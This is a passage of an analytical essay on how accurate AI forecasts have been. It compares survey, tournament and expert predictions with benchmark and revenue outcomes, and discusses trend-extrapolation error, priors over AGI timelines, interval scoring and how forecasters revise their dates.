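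Prieto doubts that some of the questions on which forecasters guessed too high were relevant to AI. One used a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of papers posted in six months, may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI had fewer practical uses.

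Despite prize money, the community did worse in this tournament than it usually does. About 70% of its forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Forecasts about two years ahead were roughly as accurate as those a few months ahead. Metaculus also analysed all its resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive guesses, though Prieto notes that they were less accurate than the site's forecasts on other subjects.

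### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Most were fairly new to the field, but they included Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came fourteenth.

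| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
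| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were fairly good. The main exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it originally used an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected this to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

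The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect partly because many people answered after the biggest surprise had already happened. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already higher than the median earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher numbers.

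The largest miss was revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, almost the same as answering 50% each time would give, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. The weapons forecast was the least accurate. A model could receive the higher weapons rating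 either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create one. Many respondents thought the first would be hard, and they did not expect the second.

### When researchers expected AI to do particular tasks

Researchers' predictions about 32 AI milestones in the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, held up well for several years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared them with events up to about the release of ChatGPT and concluded that, overall, the researchers had not expected progress to be too slow or too fast. By then, AI had begun to write high school essays, but it still could not fold laundry or beat people at the game Angry Birds.

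The predictions about mathematics in later surveys were badly wrong. In 2023 the survey listed 39 tasks, and respondents expected all but four to be feasible within ten years. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the median waits for those four:

- 12 years to work out the equations that govern a virtual world.
- 17 years to install the wiring in a new house.
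- 22 years to prove theorems that a leading mathematics journal would publish.
- 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

A further survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, put the last of these in about 2054. OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years sooner than forecast. Researchers had ranked such a problem as the hardest item on the list, above wiring a house, which requires a robot with skilled hands.

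A median of 2054 does not mean that researchers thought 2026 was impossible. If they had believed the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply this chance within two:

$$1-0.5^{2/30}\approx 4.5\%$$

A forecaster who makes dozens of such predictions should expect an occasional result that looked only 5% likely. This one attracts attention because it was the most striking miss on a long list. But AI had also proved many other open results by October, so the researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics generally and weren't just unlucky on one problem.

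Other groups came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This was an easier target because it included AI that only helped a human mathematician.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI forecasts with outcomes. It covers forecasts by superforecasters, experts, the public and company leaders. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so the comparison includes his own answers.

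| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%; most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%; other groups well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours; Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
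| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rough rule is that what they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months.

Three of Todd's own forecasts were within the range he had given, and the two that fell outside it both predicted slower progress than occurred. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, when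 it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Revenue is the one measure on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

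The well-known scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI takes about 18 months to make the progress that the scenario expected in 12. In July, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised the estimate to about 75%.

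The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between subjects. It had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The revenue predictions for 2026 were much too low. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

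The overall grade depends on some debatable choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by first grouping related predictions. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, they got 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Time horizons had grown at 104% of the pace the authors meant to predict, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It came out in April 2025, so the start and end of 2027 were 21 and 33 months away. Dividing both by the observed pace stretches the schedule:

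| Pace | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later than those in the 65% row, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The calculation also assumes that the order of events in the scenario is right, which grading the 2025 predictions cannot confirm.

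### Two more forecasters who grade themselves

In January 2026, Cotra named ten things AI might do by the end of the year. She thought the five easier tasks were each 80% likely and the five harder ones each 20% likely. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, gives their status as of 13 August.

AI had clearly done two of the ten. It could play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and several systems solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple visual novel game. Cotra half-counted a prediction that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal, because AI had done mathematics of that standard but might not have been able to explain it well enough. No AI had organised a wedding, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

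If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI would be expected to reach five of the milestones by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if progress were even. It had reached between two and four by then. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but this count alone is consistent with her original probabilities.

The *State of AI Report* is less informative because its publisher chooses the questions, grades its own predictions, and benefits if readers find AI exciting. The publisher, Air Street Capital, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Each annual report makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the previous year. Some of the predictions are easy to check. The 2024 edition correctly predicted that a conference or workshop would accept a paper written by AI, and wrongly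 predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline.

### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd's claim is right about benchmarks and mathematics. It is weaker as a general statement about AI forecasts, for several reasons.

Many of these forecasters scored their own forecasts. Todd, Cotra, Steinhardt, Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing their mistakes, and Lifland and Kokotajlo gave themselves a grade that counts against their most famous work. But people who warned that AGI might be near can admit fairly comfortably that they underestimated progress, because that mistake suggests their warning was even more justified than it seemed. The XPT avoids this problem because the institute scored other people's forecasts, and it found that they also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

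How accurate forecasts look also depends on who chooses the questions. The bold public claims on AI Forecast Ledger suggest that people overestimate AI. All four of the failed forecasts it has recorded predicted too much progress too soon, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that succeeded was about the Olympiad gold medal, which the XPT's participants had thought very unlikely. Questions about benchmarks suggest instead that people underestimate AI, because researchers can easily measure progress on benchmarks and companies work hard to raise their scores. Cotra admits that tasks that are easy to specify, like most of her ten, are also disproportionately easy for AI.

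The questions are not independent of each other either. Suppose the four AI outcomes in the XPT had nothing to do with one another. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would give this comparison:

$$\frac{0.214\times0.25\times0.435\times0.086}{0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023}\approx\frac{0.0020}{0.000031}\approx 65$$

On that assumption, the results were 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. If the four outcomes were a single surprise, it is fairer to compare the experts' average forecast of 24.6% with the superforecasters' 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes. Similarly, the many forecasts that were too low in 2025 and 2026 largely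 reflect one mistake, doubting that the faster trend after 2024 would continue.

Some forecasters who missed were also overconfident. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that no more than half could have contained the result. A forecaster could have kept the same central guess and avoided a miss by giving a wider range.

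### From benchmarks to AGI dates

People who forecast benchmark scores accurately may not be good at forecasting when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

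Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who takes rapid progress on benchmarks as a sign that AGI is fairly near, and Ege Erdil, who thinks benchmarks measure only a small part of what AI would need to replace workers. Forecasting scores on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, could not settle that dispute. Forecasting AI revenue and use at work would help more, because those figures measure whether people find AI useful. Forecasters underestimated these too, which is some evidence for earlier AGI dates, although a company may pay for a useful AI assistant that can't replace any of its workers.

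Cotra did not think her own results required her to raise her estimates for the most extreme milestones, such as AI that takes over AI research entirely. People who had almost ruled out early AGI because they expected slow progress seem to have more reason to raise theirs. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and also gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad result that AI achieved in 2025. Their reasons for thinking AGI unlikely by 2030 may still be good if they were about robots, reliability or the difficulty of real jobs, but the Olympiad result counts against any that were about how fast AI could learn to reason.

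## How wide should the range of dates be?

Two forecasters can share a median date of 2035 for AGI while one is nearly sure it will come by 2040 and the other thinks 2090 is quite possible. Past errors in projecting steady trends in other technologies give some idea of which range is more reasonable, as does the long wait for AGI since the 1950s. Both support ranges that are decades wide and extend further after the median than before it.

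### How errors in a trend grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly forecasts of technology costs go wrong. They collected price records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the cost falls by its usual percentage, which is the drift, and a random shock pushes it up or down:

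$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\mu+n_{t+1}$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift and *n* is the shock. The shocks don't fade, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. By contrast, in a model where prices always return to a fixed trend line, a forecast for twenty years ahead can look almost as certain as one for next year.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The future shocks partly cancel each other, so their share of the squared error grows in proportion to *τ*. A mistake in the drift repeats every year and never cancels, so its share grows with *τ*², although more data make it smaller. Adding the two gives:

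$$\text{average squared error}\ \propto\ \tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

With *m* = 5, this comes to 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The squared error is 25 times as large, so the typical error is five times as large. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the typical error would grow only about threefold.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts as if from various past dates, each using only six years of prices and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so shocks cancelled out less than they would if each year were independent. Using more years of data improved the forecasts about as much as it should if the underlying trends were stable.

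Even a long, steady trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast their price in 2030. They expected it to be roughly a fifth of the 2013 price, but gave a 5% chance that it would be no lower than in 2013.

The formula also shows that a trend becomes a poor guide once *τ* is larger than *m*, because most of the error then comes from having the wrong drift. The AI Futures Project uses a similar rule of thumb, expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, so both rules are reasons to be cautious about extending them past the early 2030s.

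### From the trend to the date

AGI forecasters usually want to know when a trend will reach some level, so they need the error in years, which is roughly the error in the level divided by the yearly progress. For computer memory, a typical shock equaled about ten months of progress. A forecast based on *m* = 5 that memory would reach a certain price in ten years would have a typical error of about four and a half years. Doubling the squared error to match the test results raises this to about six and a half years, which gives an 80% range of about two to 18 years.

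Memory is not unusually erratic. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so rapid progress does not make a date much easier to predict.

That calculation treats early and late errors as equally large, so it understates how wrong the forecaster could be. Suppose AGI requires ten more doublings of some measure that has been doubling once a year, which implies a wait of ten years. If the true rate is half a doubling a year faster, AGI arrives about three years earlier than forecast, but if it is half a doubling slower, AGI arrives ten years later. Errors of this size do happen. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 months in less than two years.

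Uncertainty about the target widens the range further. Farmer and Lafond's method can estimate when solar power is likely to become cheaper than a rival because both prices are measurable, but nobody knows how many doublings AGI requires. If it could take anywhere from 5 to 15, a forecaster who knew that each doubling took exactly a year would still have a ten-year range.

Several other features of the method limit what it can show about AI:

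- It covers unit costs, which are easier to compare over time than abilities.
- Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the start of a new technology doesn't know which group it will join.
- The model has no place for a lasting change in the drift. Such breaks did occur in the data, so the measured errors include them, but only at the rate they occurred in those industries.
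- None of the 53 technologies did its own research. If AI speeds up AI research, past errors may be a poor guide to future ones, especially on the early side.

Switching to another extrapolation method may not make a forecast more accurate. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so the range of dates for AGI should not narrow by much when two trend-based forecasts agree.

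### A forecast that ignores recent progress

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what chance of AGI someone should give if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year, this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. The answer is a prior, a starting probability to adjust for other evidence. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

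The simplest method treats each year as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success when that chance is constant but unknown. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 71 failures, from 1956 to 2026, the rule gives a 1 in 73 chance of success in the next year and about a 12% chance over the next ten years.

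Laplace's rule has an absurd starting point, because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in 1956 itself. It also implies a 99% chance that AGI would have arrived by now. Davidson keeps the method but lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance *p*. His preferred version extends the simple rule for doubting old forecasts, 1/(1/*p* + *n*), from one year to the next *T* years:

$$P=\frac{T}{1/p+n+T-1}$$

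With *p* = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. With *p* = 1/300 the chance over the next ten years is 10/380, or 2.6%. The same facts about the past give answers that differ by a factor of nearly five, depending on *p*.

The choice of *p* matters so much because decades of failure barely change a low starting estimate. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies a 50% chance, as judged in 1956, of AGI within about 300 years. Someone who puts the ten-year chance below 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

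Davidson chooses *p* by looking at how often comparable projects succeed, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and admits that the choice is highly subjective. The result also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for AI, rather than a calendar year, each recent year contains many trials. In 2021, that change raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%, using the central value of *p* for each definition.

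Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100, which combines these versions and gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, was only 20%. His high-end estimate was 35%. LEAP's experts now say 80%, for a somewhat different definition. If both figures are reasonable for what they measure, most of the experts' confidence must come from what AI can already do.

### How evidence should change the prior

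Evidence about what AI can do changes these priors in the same way an expert's alarm does. The table shows the updated probabilities for evidence that is 10 or 100 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as it is if AGI is further off.

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance in the next ten years | After evidence 10 times as likely if AGI is near | After evidence 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
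| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 37% | 85% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 48% |

Moderate evidence leaves people with different priors far apart. Strong evidence brings them closer together, though still not to the same answer.

Deciding which column applies is the hard part. AI that solves famous mathematics problems and writes most of the leading laboratories' code is surely more likely to exist if AGI is close. But people who thought that mastering chess required general intelligence could have said the same about a computer that mastered chess. Someone who believes that today's abilities could exist for decades without AGI will choose a number nearer 1 than 10.

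Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they have already raised their prior because computing power is growing, they can count only the surprising things AI did with that power as new evidence, not the growth itself.

### Ranges that can't all be right

Psychologists usually detect overconfidence by waiting to see how often the truth falls outside people's ranges. In Carlini's survey, which asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, overconfidence was visible before the answers were known. On the programming contest question, at least half of the 90% ranges will miss whatever the answer turns out to be, when only about a tenth should.

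Some readers gave a top figure below 50% on that question, meaning that AI would not beat half of the human contestants. Carlini thinks the best model could probably already do that when he asked. Others were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

Everyone in a well-calibrated group can miss the same question, so a single case proves little, but Carlini saw the same narrow ranges throughout the survey. They appeared both among people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and among people who thought language models would never be useful. The respondents were volunteers with nothing to gain from accuracy, so the results are weaker evidence about professionals.

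One reader gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion for the value of the leading companies, which is safe but not much use. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, balances the two faults. For an 80% range from *l* to *u*, it is:

$$S=(u-l)+10\times(\text{distance by which the range misses})$$

The interval score for an 80% range is its width in years plus ten times the number of years by which it misses, so a lower score is better. Suppose one person's 80% range for AGI is 2027 to 2035 and another's is 2027 to 2085. If AGI arrives in 2030, they score 8 and 58, and the first person rightly does better. If it arrives in 2040, both score 58. If it arrives in 2050, the first scores 158 and the second still scores 58. A narrow range is worth giving only if the forecaster thinks a miss is unlikely.

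### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had median dates for AGI of December 2030 and January 2035, respectively. Those medians were only about four years apart, but each forecaster's 80% range for superintelligence spanned more than a century, from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Lifland.

The range is long partly because superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had given only a 6% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050. That is consistent with a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive by 2195 only if he thought AI might become general and then stall for more than a century, or if the long range came from the model before he adjusted it.

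Lifland's forecast for AI that fully automates coding was also very lopsided. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085, so his range extended five years before the median and more than fifty years after it.

Anyone who wants to combine several people's forecasts needs to include both sources of spread:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within each person's forecast}+\text{variance between people}$$

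Suppose two forecasters have average dates four years apart, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 15 years. The variance within the forecasts is 225 and the variance between them is 4. The combined standard deviation is 15.1 years, so the disagreement adds almost nothing to it. In a case like this, charts that show only each person's median leave out nearly all of the uncertainty.

The spread between people's forecasts also depends on who answers the survey. In February 2026, 59 participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, answered a survey about AGI. Half of their median dates lay between about 2032 and 2037. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys used different definitions, but they also had different respondents, and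 members of a small field who read each other's work tend to agree.

Forecasters can agree and still be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

### How two forecasters changed their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept unusually full records of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

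| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are approximate. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess at the median implied by a 30% chance by 2040, and the forecast he made in November 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

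Lifland's first forecast was late partly because he suspected that people who choose to work on AI safety are biased towards early dates. He moved his forecast to 2050 after underestimating AI's mathematics scores in 2022, and to 2038 after GPT-4. In 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo cited arguments about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and slowing gains from larger training runs. Lifland cited corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

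Several newspapers exaggerated this change by comparing the mode of the old forecast with figures based on newer medians. *AI 2027* was set in the year its authors thought most likely, which is the mode. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the mode comes before the median, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

The direction reversed in 2026, beginning with the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo still gave only an even chance that AI would be able to replace all human AI researchers before 2029. Three months later, he and his co-authors settled on 2027.

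### Why nobody should expect to revise in a known direction

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and that he expected his next update to be earlier, but he left his median unchanged. The following April, he moved it earlier by well over a year. FutureSearch's comparison includes a similar admission from its author, who said he had a feeling about which way he would move next and that this was a reason to move now.

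That reasoning follows from the rules of probability. If *A* is AGI by 2035 and *E* is some piece of good news about AI progress, then:

$$P(A)=P(E)\,P(A\mid E)+P(\text{no }E)\,P(A\mid\text{no }E)$$

Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold after hearing the news, weighted by how likely each is. If a forecaster gives *A* a 50% chance, and thinks good news is 70% likely and would raise it to 55%, then the absence of good news must lower it to about 38% to keep the average at 50%. A small rise can be more likely than a fall, as long as the possible fall is larger. A forecaster who expects to be at 55% on average next month should say 55% today.

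Median dates don't obey this rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060, and will learn next year which is right. The median is 2030, so it can only stay there or move 30 years later. The chance of AGI by 2035 does obey the rule, because it is 60% now and has a 60% chance of becoming 100% and a 40% chance of becoming 0%, which averages 60%. Kokotajlo's remark was about the timing of his forecast in general, so it is not strictly a contradiction, but the rule suggests he should have used his private information at once.

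A long series of revisions in one direction is also suspicious. Lifland's forecast moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only about 6% of the time. The most likely mistake is giving too little weight to each new piece of evidence, as people do when they adjust halfway to a new trend and wait to see if it lasts.

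Bad luck is another possibility, since one large surprise can take several years to unfold. When many forecasters change their dates together, as they did in early 2026, they are mostly reacting to the same few models, so their changes are closer to one independent revision than to a dozen.

Reversals in a forecast can be a sign of the opposite fault, overreacting to a few months of news. In under two years, Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back. But a sensible forecaster should expect some movement in both directions, and a three-year shift is small compared with the ranges he was giving.

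The revisions also show how wide a range needs to be. In 2021 Lifland's views were close to a published forecast that gave transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Four years later his median for AGI was 2031. A range that left out the earliest 10% of his 2021 forecast would probably have excluded 2031.
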